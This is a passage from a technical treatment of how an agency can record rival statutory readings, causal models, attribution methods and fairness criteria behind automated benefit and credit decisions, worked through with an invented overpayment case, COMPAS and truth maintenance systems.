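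This suits an agency whose records already use RDF, and it works for any kind of claim. But RDF does not specify whether storing a graph means accepting its content. Many databases let a query treat all graphs as one. Such a query would return three different earnings figures for the first fortnight, one from each reading, without showing who asserted them.

The Data Privacy Vocabulary, which a W3C community group maintains, has a core of general terms for describing what an organisation does with personal data, such as the purpose, the recipient and the legal basis. Separate extensions add terms for specific laws. A shop could record once that it gives customers' addresses to a courier for deliveries. It could then use the extension for the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, to state that it relies on Article 6(1)(b), which covers processing needed for a contract. A branch under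 a different law could keep the first entry and replace the second.

A benefits agency could divide its vocabulary the same way, with "shift" and "payment" in the core and each statute's "earnings" in an extension. But an extension identifies only the provision, not the reading, since two lawyers can cite Article 6(1)(b) and disagree about what it covers. The core also includes some legal terms, such as "data controller", which comes from European legislation.

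### Writing a reading so that lawyers can check it

In the Calculemus method, developed in the Netherlands, lawyers divide a legal text into acts, duties and facts. For each one they fill in a form, called a frame, with fragments taken directly from the text. The frames use a notation called FLINT, and programmers can translate them into an executable version, eFLINT. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller, 2025) shows a frame for the act of helping to contract a valid marriage. The frame lists who may perform the act, the attempted marriage it acts on and the spouses, and it records the result, which is that a valid marriage exists.

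The method separates interpreting the norm, deciding which facts of a case match its terms, and assessing the case. Van Binsbergen and colleagues explain that the first two are subjective and may be disputed in court, while a computer can do the third without ambiguity. A lawyer who filled in a frame for "earnings for the fortnight" would have to state what makes money count as earnings for that fortnight, which would make the choice of date explicit. To keep all three readings, the agency would need three versions of the frame.

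Catala, the language for coding legislation, puts each piece of code beside the statutory text it implements, so a lawyer can compare them. It can also directly express a general rule with exceptions. *CUTECat* (2024), a paper on automatic testing of Catala programs, gives the example of a tax with a general rate of 20 percent, reduced to 10 percent for incomes up to $10,000 and to 15 percent for people with at least three children. A parent of three who earns $9,000 meets both exceptions. If the code does not rank the exceptions, Catala reports a conflict instead of choosing a rate.

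*Closing the Loop* (2026), which proposes an extension of Catala, treats such a conflict as a sign that the statute is ambiguous and an empty result as a sign that it has a gap. This can catch clashes between provisions, but it would not help in the benefit case, because a program that counts wages when paid gives each claimant one definite amount. No conflict appears until someone codes a second reading. Bae notes that a Catala team found small interpretive choices in French housing benefits through legal analysis and interviews, not by comparing outputs.

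*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes pairing ordinary legal text with coded clauses that do not have to restate it. The proposal mainly concerns contracts that govern AI agents, which are programs that act on someone's behalf. A contract might require an agent to act "as a good agent", and the paired code might require it to ask for instructions five times a day on how many cinema tickets to buy. The code determines what the agent may do while it is acting, but in a later dispute the ordinary words prevail unless the parties have agreed otherwise.

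Under the same proposal, each decision would also record the identifier and version of every legislative provision applied. Because an amendment can change the law retrospectively, the record would store the date on which a provision applied to an act separately from the version in force when the program evaluated it.

If the agency worked this way, "earnings for the fortnight" would keep its ordinary legal meaning while a coded clause counted wages by payment date. The claimant could then argue that the statute means something else without showing a fault in the program, which is an advantage over treating code as the law. But the agency would still pay or demand money according to the coded clause, and the claimant would have to object afterwards. Pairing also does not store the rival readings, which would need their own entries.

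### Ranking readings and reasoning across them

Once the layer holds several readings, a program can choose among them or compare them. Defeasible deontic logic is suited to choosing. It ranks rules about obligations and permissions, as Turnip, the Australian copyright coders' language, does. Cristani and colleagues illustrate it with a ban on U-turns at traffic lights and a sign that permits them. Two readings of the benefit statute could become these rules, where ⇒ means "normally leads to":

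worked: the shifts were in the first fortnight ⇒ the wage counts in the first fortnight

paid: the payment was in the second fortnight ⇒ the wage does not count in the first fortnight

Both conditions hold, so the rules clash. If neither rule outranks the other, the logic proves neither conclusion. If someone adds the ranking "paid > worked", the logic proves that the wage does not count in the first fortnight. Adding a ranking is a convenient way to represent a binding court ruling, because the losing rule stays in the file. But the ranking is itself a legal claim, so the agency should store it in the interpretive layer with a source and a date, and the claimant must be able to supply a different one.

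Standpoint logic compares perspectives without choosing between them. *Pushing the Boundaries of Tractable Multiperspective Reasoning* (2023) explains its two main operators, □ₛ and ◇ₛ. The formula □ₛ p means that p is unequivocal according to standpoint s, and ◇ₛ p means that p is conceivable according to s. *Automating Reasoning with Standpoint Logic via Nested Sequents* (2022) describes a universal standpoint, written *, that covers all perspectives, so □* p means that p is undisputed.

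Suppose the agency's lawyers accept either "worked" or "paid", and no other reading. The following would then hold:

□_agency (the claimant owes 25)

◇_agency (earnings in the first fortnight were 0)

◇_agency (earnings in the first fortnight were 1,400)

□* (the benefit due in the first fortnight was not 500)

The first line holds because both readings give the same debt, and the last holds because none of the three gives 500 as the correct amount. In *Non-Monotonic S4F Standpoint Logic (Extended Version with Proofs)* (2025), a standpoint can also inherit another's commitments through a sharpening statement. A regional office could use one to adopt everything in the national manual and add details of its own.

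Adding standpoints to a logic need not take much extra computing time. *How to Agree to Disagree* (2022) proves that, for a range of logics, it does not make reasoning more complex. *Automated reasoning support for Standpoint-OWL 2* (2023) presents a tool that translates standpoint statements into a standard web language so that existing software can process them. Its example uses two definitions of forest, one based on land cover and the other on land use. Legal readings are a natural application, but an agency using the tool would have to do much of the legal modelling itself.

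### Who stores more than one reading

Public bodies use several of these tools. Blycha and colleagues report that the French public finance administration codes parts of tax law in Catala, and that the Australian state of New South Wales translated a 2020 gaming regulation into code and built a compliance tool on it. The Dutch Tax Administration developed RegelSpraak, a restricted form of Dutch. According to *Managing Administrative Law Cases using an Adaptable Model-driven Norm-enforcing Tool* (2025), both computers and legal experts can read it. But Blycha and colleagues find that most government work on coded rules is still at the pilot stage. Van Binsbergen and colleagues count 11 software systems that use eFLINT, one of which is in operational use.

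These projects show that agencies can keep code traceable to legal text, but not that they routinely keep rival readings of that text. An administration normally codes the reading it intends to apply and has little reason to fund its opponents' versions. The clearest cases of coding several readings and running them on the same data come from research, such as Bae's two readings of the Korean addendum.

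Another example is *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (Coppola, 2026), which applied three interpretations of an Italian electoral provision to the votes of the 2022 general election. Its program matched the official results for 389 of the 391 seats it covered when using the interpretation officials apply in practice. A more literal, step-by-step interpretation replaced four of the deputies elected under the first with four others. The third left two seats that no rule in the text could fill.

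### Ways the layer can fail

If ten provisions affect a decision and each has two readings, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to choose one reading of each. With three readings per provision, there are 59,049. Writing a program for every combination would be impractical. An agency should instead store readings by provision, which takes 20 entries in the first case, and represent each party's framework as a list of ten references to those entries.

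Each entry should also list the other readings it interacts with. In the Korean study, a second open question was when the three-year grace period starts. For a company that the addendum covers, the start date matters only if the company can use the grace period at all, so the four combinations of readings give at most three different rules. Bae checked whether the start date affected the finding about the addendum. With the later start, company reports still favoured the "never" reading, by 118 to 55.

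A single entry can also leave many choices open. Under the step-by-step interpretation that Coppola coded, the result depends on the order in which officials process 27 constituencies, and the text does not specify that order. There are about 1.1 × 10²⁸ possible orders, and 1,000 random ones produced 560 different outcomes. The interpretation used in practice gives the same result in any order, apart from ties. A tester can detect such a gap by shuffling the input and checking whether the output changes.

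Another failure is that people mistake the default reading for the law. Diver warns in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies* that people may treat a benefit calculator's output as legally accurate when it is not. If the agency's website shows "benefit due: 175" for the second fortnight, few claimants will suspect that another reading gives 800. The agency can reduce this risk by displaying the reading and its source next to each amount. It can also make the reading a required input with no preset value, so that the program stops if nobody has chosen one. When an official then chooses a reading for a whole class of cases, the shared record can include that choice and its date.

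Finally, a provenance field may be filled in without identifying where a reading came from. "Source: legislation" fits all three readings, and "source: legal team" doesn't name a person who can answer questions. Databases often fill these fields automatically with the account that loaded the row, which identifies the source of the data entry rather than of the reading. Standards only partly prevent this. OASIS distinguishes the agent who wrote a coded rule from the authority with power to make or endorse the norm, but it allows the agent to be a database or a bot, and a file can be valid even if its references don't lead to useful information.

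A simple check is to ask someone outside the project to use the entry to find the document, compare its words with the stored reading, and name the body that issued it. If they cannot, the field should state that the source is unknown and give the program version in which the reading first appeared.

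## Recording the causal and fairness assumptions behind an explanation

A reading of the statute determines what the agency should have paid, but explaining why its program used earnings of 750 for each fortnight, and so paid 500, requires a causal claim. Suppose an official entered an estimate before the payslip arrived, and nobody kept a record of the entry. The agency believes the official entered 750, while the claimant believes the official entered 700 and a software fault added 50. Both accounts are consistent with the shared record.

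### Causal models and counterfactuals

A structural causal model expresses such an account as equations. As *Algorithmic Accountability in Context* (2021) defines it, the model has exogenous variables, whose values it takes as given, and endogenous variables, whose values it explains. A function calculates each endogenous variable from the others. In the benefit case, the official's entry is exogenous, while the earnings the program used and the payment are endogenous. Both parties accept the formula for the payment, but they disagree about the step before it:

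Agency: earnings used = entry

Claimant: earnings used = entry + 50

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in calculating counterfactuals in three steps: infer the exogenous values from what happened, change the variable in question, and recalculate everything that depends on it.

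The two models differ on what the agency would have paid if the program had used the entry unchanged. From earnings of 750, the agency's model implies an entry of 750, which would have led to a payment of 500, and the claimant's model implies an entry of 700, which would have led to 525. The same record therefore supports both "the estimate caused the payment of 500" and "the fault caused it" until someone finds a log of the entry or tests the old program.

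"The score caused the denial" is also a claim about what would have happened with a different score. If the auditor in the earlier example is right about the missing document, a better score might not have changed the decision. Determining whether it would have requires a model of how the system uses the score and the missing document together.

Evidence can refute a causal model, but *Algorithmic Accountability in Context* warns that another model will probably fit the same data. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) explains that even models that agree about the effects of every intervention can imply different counterfactuals for individuals. Suppose an agency sends reminder letters to a random half of its claimants, and 50 percent of each group reply. The letters may have affected nobody, or half of all claimants may reply only if reminded and the other half only if not reminded.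 The trial fits both accounts, so it cannot establish whether a letter made a particular claimant reply.

### But-for and proximate cause

Lawyers also reason with counterfactuals. Under the but-for test, conduct caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. *Algorithmic Accountability in Context* discusses a fatal crash in Arizona, where a self-driving Uber test car failed to recognise a pedestrian. The safety driver was distracted and did not brake in time, and the manufacturer's emergency brake was off because it interfered with the self-driving system. The paper gives two possible formulas for whether the car changes course:

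change of course = brake or software or driver

change of course = (brake and software) or driver

In the crash, the driver, the software and the brake all failed to act. Under the "or" formula, action by any one of them would have changed the car's course, so each failure is a but-for cause. Under the "and" formula, the software and the brake could have changed the car's course only if both had worked, so only the driver's failure passes the but-for test on its own. Another of the paper's models has no link between the driver and the car's course, so the driver is not a cause in that model.

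The but-for test also gives an odd result when either of two factors would have been enough to produce the decision. If a low score and a missing document would each have led to a denial on its own, neither is a but-for cause. Courts in several countries relax the test in such cases.

Passing the but-for test is usually not enough for liability. American lawyers call the further requirement proximate cause, and English and Australian lawyers usually call it remoteness or scope of liability. Suppose a manager had swapped shifts on the day of the crash, and the usual driver would have been watching the road. The swap is a but-for cause of the death, but a court would be unlikely to call it a proximate cause, because a death is not a foreseeable result of an ordinary shift change. The driver's inattention is a much stronger candidate, because a safety driver is there to prevent this kind of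 harm.

An assumption about whether the usual driver would have braked is causal, while one about how far responsibility should extend is partly normative. An entry that reads only "caused by" does not distinguish between them, so it should also name the test used.

### Two attributions for one model

SHAP, which divided up the loan score in the earlier example, is an attribution method. ("Attribution" has a different meaning here than it does for the statements about sources in the shared record.) SHAP is based on the Shapley value from game theory. The calculation reveals the inputs one at a time, measures how much each changes the expected output, and averages the changes over every possible order.

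Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a very small model to show that the result depends on what "expected output" means. In an invented version of their example, a lender's model has two inputs. x₁ is 1 for applicants who live in a certain district, x₂ is 1 for applicants who belong to a minority, and each is 0 for everyone else. Half the applicants live in the district, and these are exactly the minority applicants, so x₂ always equals x₁. The model outputs x₁ as its risk score and ignores x₂. The average score is 0.5, and an applicant from the district scores 1.

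| What is known about the applicant | Expected score, interventional | Expected score, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 | 1 | 1 |

The methods differ only when x₂ alone is known. The interventional method sets x₂ to 1 and draws x₁ from all applicants, which leaves the average at 0.5. The conditional method averages over the applicants who have x₂ = 1, all of whom also have x₁ = 1. In each bracket below, the first number is the change when x₁ comes first, and the second is the change when x₂ comes first.

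Interventional: x₁ gets ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, and x₂ gets ½ × (0 + 0) = 0

Conditional: x₁ gets ½ × (0.5 + 0) = 0.25, and x₂ gets ½ × (0 + 0.5) = 0.25

The lender could truthfully report that minority status contributed nothing to the score, while a critic could just as truthfully attribute half of the difference from the average to it.

The interventional method assumes that an explanation should credit only the inputs the program uses. Its drawback is that it tests the program on impossible applicants, such as minority members outside the district. The conditional method assumes that an input deserves credit for the information it carries, and it requires an additional model of how the inputs vary together. Janzing and colleagues favour the interventional method. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes the drawbacks of both and reports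 that some researchers see credit for an unused input as an advantage, because it can reveal indirect influence.

A reader who sees only "SHAP" in the record cannot tell whether the agency used the conditional or the interventional version. According to *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), the paper that introduced SHAP defined the conditional version but in practice approximated it with the interventional one.

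"Interventional" here refers only to changing the program's inputs. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a version that also accounts for how features affect each other in the world. If segregation means that minority status determines where people live, setting x₂ to 1 also sets x₁ to 1, and each input gets 0.25. If minority status has no effect on where people live, x₁ gets 0.5 and x₂ gets 0. The attribution then depends on a causal claim about housing that isn't in the lender's code.

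In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions, including the exact output being explained, the baseline, and the rule for treating absent inputs. They also warn that no standard method shows that a feature caused a prediction unless strong further assumptions are made.

The baseline a lender compares an applicant with can change the main reason it gives for refusing credit. American lenders must give such reasons, and *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes two comparisons that the official guidance suggests. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those who only just passed. Suppose an applicant has 20 points for income and 10 for length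 of employment. If all applicants average 22 and 18, the main reason is length of employment. If those who only just passed average 30 and 14, the main reason is income.

### Hidden assumptions in counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation tells someone what change to the inputs would have led to a different decision, such as "with $6,000 more income, you would have got the loan". *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposes finding the smallest such change and makes no claim about causes in the world. The explanation describes how the program behaves, but applicants are likely to take it as advice.

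Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions behind that use. The most important is that a change in an input corresponds to something a person can do. Suppose a lender approves anyone for whom:

income in thousands of dollars + 6 × years in current job ≥ 58

An applicant who earns $40,000 and has two years in the job scores 52. Another $6,000 would raise the score to the required 58, so the applicant takes a new job that pays $46,000. This resets years in the job to zero, and the score falls to 46. Staying six more months and getting a $3,000 raise would have worked, since 43 + 15 = 58. The explanation was accurate about the formula but did not mention years in the job, which the applicant needed to protect.

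Another assumption is that the lender can compare changes to different inputs using only its data. Barocas and colleagues imagine one lender whose data equate $5,000 of income with a year of employment and another whose data equate $10,000 with a year. The applicant needs either $6,000 more income or one more year of employment. The first lender would treat the extra year as the smaller change, and the second would choose the extra income. Neither lender accounts for which change is easier for this applicant.

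Counterfactual explanations also assume that a decision can be separated from the rest of someone's life, but an applicant who follows advice to stay in a job may miss out on better health insurance elsewhere. They assume that the model is stable, although lenders retrain models, and that moving in the recommended direction always helps, although a model might score two to four years in a job higher than five. Finally, they assume that there are only two outcomes, although a loan can come at various interest rates.

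A causal model can deal with some of these problems, if people agree on one. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) gives a mortgage example in which the data fit two causal models, one where savings reduce debt and one where debt prevents saving. The advice that takes the least effort under each model fails under the other, while a plan to change both savings and debt takes slightly more effort but works under either.

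Such a plan does not always exist. In one of their simulations with 1,000 cases, requiring advice to work under every plausible causal graph produced advice in 341 cases, and it succeeded in 251 of them. A looser requirement produced advice in 436 cases, but it succeeded in only 184. An agency that measured only how many people received advice would have judged the looser requirement an improvement.

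### Fairness under rival causal models

Counterfactual fairness applies the same reasoning to discrimination. A prediction is counterfactually fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Valério and colleagues imagine a tax authority that predicts fraud from income, measured from 0 to 1. Nationality is 1 for locals and 0 for immigrants, and their causal model is:

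income = 0.5 + 0.2 × nationality + individual factor

Bob is a local with an income of 0.9, so his individual factor is 0.2, and his income would be 0.7 if he were an immigrant. The program is fair to Bob if it makes the same prediction for both incomes. Someone who thinks nationality has no effect on income would say Bob's income would still be 0.9 if he were an immigrant, and would consider any program fair if it used only income.

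In 2017 Russell, Kusner and colleagues, in *When Worlds Collide*, proposed a way to train predictors that are fair under several causal models at once. Exact fairness is too demanding, because every model adds restrictions, and eventually only a predictor that gives everyone the same score can satisfy them all. The method therefore allows a tolerance, ε, and calculates a penalty for each person under each causal model:

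penalty = max(0, |actual prediction − counterfactual prediction| − ε)

Training minimises the prediction errors plus a weight, λ, times the penalties. Suppose ε is 0.1 and someone's score is 0.60. If changing the person's race would make the score 0.52 under one causal model and 0.45 under another, the penalties are 0 and 0.05. Raising λ gives up more accuracy to remove the 0.05 penalty. Russell and colleagues rejected averaging over the models because an acceptable average can hide a large violation under one of them.

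The method was tested on the grades of American law students and on reoffending by defendants in Broward County, Florida, with two causal models for each. A stricter tolerance made the law school predictions less accurate. For the defendants, predictors under strict settings clearly outperformed one that treated everyone alike, and they approached the accuracy of unrestricted predictors as the tolerance grew. But the fairness condition had to hold for only 95 percent of people, and it gives no assurance if both causal models are wrong.

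Valério and colleagues replaced the handmade models with hundreds of graphs generated by software. They audited existing classifiers by repeatedly resampling the data, finding the causal graphs that fitted each sample, and recalculating the counterfactuals under every graph. For the Florida data, they assumed that nothing else in the data causes race, age or sex, and obtained 352 graphs. They tested three classifiers that did not use race as an input. Among white defendants predicted not to reoffend, changing race to Black still reversed an average of 27 to 42 percent of the predictions, depending on the classifier. The results varied little from graph to graph.

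In their test on artificial data, the result depended heavily on the causal assumption. When they assumed only that group membership came before the other two variables, changing the group reversed 58 to 60 percent of unfavourable predictions. When they ruled out an effect of group membership on one of those variables, the figure fell below 1 percent. A narrow range shows that the admitted graphs give similar results, but the assumption used to admit them may still be false.

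*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) presents a method for training fair predictors using a partly known causal graph over clusters of variables. On three real datasets, the method did better on average than most alternatives. The true causal models for those datasets are unknown, so the paper measured unfairness using graphs from earlier work, and the favourable results depend on those graphs.

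*Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) treats disagreement between causal graphs as something to record. The researchers ran three methods of finding causal graphs on the same American census data. One found both direct and indirect paths from sex to salary. Another found a direct path from sex but no path from race. The most cautious found a fully directed path only from marital status. The second result supports recording that "this method found no path from race", but not that "race does not affect salary".

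The proposed "Causal Card" has six fields: the fairness claim and its context, the causal models considered, the main assumptions and omissions, how well the finding holds under other assumptions, its status (stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved), and the institution's response. The status applies to a particular claim rather than a whole causal graph, because a graph may support one claim well and leave another unresolved.

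### COMPAS and conflicting fairness criteria

People can also agree on every number and still disagree about fairness. COMPAS is a tool that scores American defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, a 2016 analysis by Larson, Mattu and colleagues for the news organisation ProPublica, found that the tool's predictions were correct at similar rates for white defendants (59 percent) and Black defendants (63 percent). But among people who did not reoffend, 45 percent of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23 percent of white defendants.

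*Response to ProPublica*, published by the tool's maker, Northpointe, under its later name, equivant, rejected the conclusion that the tool was racially biased. Its defence was predictive parity, which means that people the tool flags are equally likely to reoffend whatever their race. ProPublica answered that this might satisfy judges, who use the scores, but looks very different to defendants the tool wrongly classifies as future criminals.

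*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) shows why both sides could be right about the numbers. The base rate is the share of a group that reoffends. Precision is the share of flagged people who reoffend, the miss rate is the share of reoffenders whom the tool does not flag, and the false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags. For any group:

false positive rate = base rate ÷ (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × (1 − miss rate)

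Suppose a tool has a precision of 0.7 and a miss rate of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 350 | 140 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 150 of 500 | 60 of 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

A person who does not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in the group with the higher base rate, although flagged people in both groups are equally likely to reoffend. Lowering that group's false positive rate to 7.5 percent at the same precision would mean missing 82.5 percent of its reoffenders. Better predictions could shrink the gap, but no tool can equalise precision, miss rates and false positive rates together when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect.

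A claim that a tool discriminates is incomplete unless it specifies a fairness criterion. False positive rates can differ between groups even when a score means the same thing for each group, and equal precision does not show that the burden of mistakes is acceptable. The shared record can hold the counts, but each verdict belongs in the interpretive layer with its criterion and source.

The identity does not justify every gap in error rates. The reoffending rates in the COMPAS data were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. If the tool had had the same precision and miss rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, with base rates unchanged, the false positive rate for white defendants would have been a little over 27 percent. Their actual rate was lower, at 23 percent, largely because the tool missed 48 percent of white reoffenders and only 28 percent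 of Black ones.

Base rates can also be disputed. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a processing error had raised the two-year reoffending rate in ProPublica's dataset from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The error affected precision but had little effect on false positive rates. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (Kirat, Tambou and colleagues, 2022) adds that crime-prediction tools learn from arrests, which differ by neighbourhood and race and are a biased measure of crime.

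Kirat and colleagues regard the choice between fairness criteria as a social one, which legal systems make differently. American employment guidelines treat it as a sign of discrimination when one group's selection rate is below 80 percent of another's. The tool in the invented example clears 500 people in one group and 800 in the other, a ratio of 62.5 percent, so it would fail this test too. An American claimant must also identify the specific practice that caused the disparity, a requirement with no equivalent in Europe. A claimant with the same statistics might therefore need a causal model in one court but not in another.

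### Fields to record

Each explanation or fairness claim in the interpretive layer needs the following fields, in addition to the source and date that every entry has.

| Field | What to enter | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Causal model | The variables, the assumed effects between them, and known omissions | The explanation contains "because", but nobody can say what would have happened otherwise |
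| Attribution method | The exact version, such as "interventional Shapley values", and the output it explains | The entry reads only "SHAP" |
| Comparison group | The people or baseline values behind the comparison | A letter gives "low income" as a reason without saying lower than whose |
| Fairness criterion | The rate or prediction that should be equal, and between which groups | A report calls the tool "unbiased" without naming a rate |
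| Who chose each | The person or body responsible for each choice, with the date and reason | The settings are the software's defaults, and no official has reviewed them |

In the benefit case, the agency should store two causal models for the payments of 500, its own and the claimant's, each labelled with its proposer's name. It can record the attribution method as "not applicable", because the program uses a coded formula. A blank could also mean that nobody had considered the question. The comparison group and fairness criterion become relevant if the claimant argues, for instance, that the agency's estimates are wrong more often for casual workers than for salaried ones.

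## Working out which assumptions a decision depends on

After storing readings, causal models and fairness criteria in an interpretive layer, an agency still has to work out which of them affect a particular decision. In the benefit case, a three-row table was enough to show that the debt is 25 whether wages count when worked or when paid. A real decision may depend on dozens of provisions, some of which matter only in combination, so an agency needs a more systematic method.

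In artificial intelligence, de Kleer's *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) showed how a program can attach to each conclusion the assumptions it depends on. A truth maintenance system (TMS) is a program that records how conclusions follow from one another. Earlier systems held one consistent set of beliefs at a time and had to abandon it to explore a rival assumption. De Kleer's version can keep incompatible assumptions side by side.

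De Kleer wanted the system partly for finding faults in electronic circuits. Provan's *The Computational Complexity of Assumption-Based Truth Maintenance Systems* (1988) describes a circuit of three multipliers and two adders in which one output is 10 when it should be 12. That output depends on two multipliers and one adder, so those three cannot all be working. An engineer uses such a contradiction to decide which assumption to give up. In a legal dispute, tracking assumptions in the same way can show which conclusions would still hold if a reading turned out to be wrong.

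### A second legal question

So far, the invented statute has let the agency offset one fortnight against the other. Now suppose its wording on this point is unclear. On the "netted" reading, the agency subtracts an underpayment in one fortnight from an overpayment in the other. On the "separate" reading, each overpayment is its own debt, and no underpayment reduces it. The Australian youth allowance litigation raised a similar question.

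| How wages count | Debt if netted | Debt if separate |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | None | None |
| When worked | 25 | 325 |
| When paid | 25 | 325 |

Under spreading, both payments of 500 are too low, so there is no debt either way. Under each of the other readings, one payment is 325 too high and the other is 300 too low.

### Assumptions, environments and labels

De Kleer divides the work between a reasoning program, which draws conclusions, and a tracking program, which records what they depend on. The tracking program treats every statement, such as one about a debt of 325, as a symbol and does not interpret its content. The reasoning program therefore has to send it each inference as a justification of the form "if all of these statements hold, so does that one".

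A premise is a statement that holds unconditionally, while an assumption is one the program accepts provisionally. In the benefit case, the entries in the shared record are premises and the five readings are assumptions. Case describes extension stability as a counterpart of de Kleer's method for records, since both allow frameworks that contradict one another.

An environment is a set of assumptions, such as {worked, netted}. De Kleer calls a contradictory environment a "nogood". The four nogoods in the benefit case are {spread, worked}, {spread, paid}, {worked, paid} and {netted, separate}. Any larger set that contains a nogood is also contradictory, so the program stores only the smallest nogoods. The case's five assumptions form 32 possible environments, including the empty one, and 12 of these are consistent.

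The label of a conclusion lists the environments that support it. Each environment must be consistent and sufficient for the conclusion, and none may contain another. Together, they must cover every consistent way of reaching the conclusion.

| Conclusion | Label |
|---|---|
| The first fortnight was overpaid by 325 | {worked} |
| The second fortnight was overpaid by 325 | {paid} |
| Overpayments before any set-off total 325 | {worked}, {paid} |
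| The two payments together were 25 too high | {worked}, {paid} |
| The debt is 25 | {worked, netted}, {paid, netted} |
| The debt is 325 | {worked, separate}, {paid, separate} |
| A debt exists | {worked, netted}, {paid, netted}, {worked, separate}, {paid, separate} |
| No debt exists | {spread} |

The last label does not include netting because spreading is enough on its own. The program would delete {spread, netted} because it contains {spread}.

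When the reasoning program sends a new justification, the tracking program updates the labels as follows:

1. For each justification of the conclusion, it picks one environment from the label of every statement the justification relies on and merges them. It does this for every possible combination.
2. It deletes any merged set that contains a nogood or a smaller set in the same list.
3. If the label has not changed, it stops.
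4. If the conclusion is a contradiction, it stores the sets as nogoods and deletes them, and anything containing them, from every label.
5. Otherwise, it repeats the process for each conclusion that relies on this one.

The process always ends, because there are only so many assumptions to combine.

For example, "the debt is 325" follows from "overpayments before any set-off total 325" and "separate". The first statement has the label {worked}, {paid}, and the second has the label {separate}. Merging them gives {worked, separate} and {paid, separate}. Neither contains a nogood, so the program keeps both and then updates the label of "a debt exists".

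The deletions in step 2 can expose a serious mistake. Suppose one office reviews the first fortnight and counts wages when the work is done, while another reviews the second and counts them when they are paid. Each finds an overpayment of 325, and together they demand 650. The only environment that could support this demand is {worked, paid, separate}, which contains the nogood {worked, paid}, so step 2 deletes it and leaves the demand's label empty. This means that no consistent reading of the statute supports the total, even though each office's position is defensible.

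### A debt whichever way netting is decided

Each of the four environments in the label for "a debt exists" includes an answer to the netting question. But the table of debts shows that netting affects only the amount owed. If wages count when worked, the claimant owes something whichever answer is assumed.

The basic algorithm cannot draw this conclusion. It can record that "netted" and "separate" cannot both be true, but not that one of them must be, because a justification can only state that certain assumptions together lead to a result. Wotawa's lecture slides, *ATMS*, show how to add a statement that at least one of several assumptions holds, written "choose", along with an extra inference rule. As Wotawa states it for nogoods, the rule is that if A and B each contradict C, and either A or B must hold, then C is impossible.

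The same reasoning works for labels. Given choose{netted, separate}, the program takes one environment for each alternative, removes the alternatives and merges what is left:

{worked, netted} and {worked, separate} give {worked}

{paid, netted} and {paid, separate} give {paid}

These shorter environments replace the original four, so the label for "a debt exists" becomes {worked}, {paid}. The label for "the debt is 325" does not change, because the amount does depend on netting. Reiter and de Kleer (1987) generalise the system to accept any combination of "or" and "not", which covers this step.

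The "choose" statement is also a legal claim, because it assumes that the statute allows only two answers. A lawyer might propose a third, such as offsetting an underpayment only when the claimant asks. The agency should store the statement in the interpretive layer with a source, like any other reading.

### How the cost grows

With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ environments, and in the worst case the program has to consider all of them. De Kleer nevertheless considers the system practical with 1,000 assumptions, because contradictions usually involve only a few assumptions, and each contradictory set rules out every larger set that contains it. Provan, however, proves that the computation needed to generate labels grows exponentially with the number of assumptions for almost all inputs, and concludes that even moderately large problems need restructuring.

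Labels can also be too long to use. Suppose a claimant's record has 20 disputed deductions of 10 each, and the question is whether they total at least 100. Any ten are enough, so the label contains 184,756 environments. Selman and Levesque (1990) prove in *Abductive and Default Reasoning* that finding even one explanation in terms of a given set of assumptions is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

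These results should not deter an agency with a handful of open questions. Rival readings exclude one another, which immediately removes most environments, and many provisions do not apply to a given claimant. According to Reiter and de Kleer, a program can either store the justifications and calculate support only when someone asks, or calculate everything in advance so that it can answer later questions quickly. An agency that examines dependence only on appeal would probably prefer the first option.

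### Choosing among conflicting arguments

A label shows what supports a conclusion, but not which reading to adopt. An official who has to issue a decision must choose a reading, and argumentation frameworks are one way to do so. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) represents a dispute as a set of arguments, some of which attack others. A group of arguments can be accepted together if no member attacks another and the group attacks every outside argument that attacks a member.

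In the benefit case, the arguments for the three ways of counting wages all attack one another:

spread ⇄ worked, worked ⇄ paid, paid ⇄ spread

Each argument can be accepted on its own, because it attacks both of its attackers in return. The graph therefore allows three positions and gives no reason to prefer any of them. A more cautious rule, which accepts only unattacked arguments and any arguments they defend, would accept nothing here.

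Priorities can break the deadlock. Dung's original framework has none, but later versions cancel an attack if its target ranks higher than the attacker. Suppose the country's highest court has endorsed "paid", and the official ranks that argument above the other two. The graph becomes:

paid → spread, paid → worked, spread ⇄ worked

Nothing now attacks "paid", so the official accepts it and rejects the two arguments it attacks. If the official instead ranked both "worked" and "paid" above "spread", but neither above the other, two positions would remain. A debt exists under both positions, so the official could establish that there is one without deciding which reading is right.

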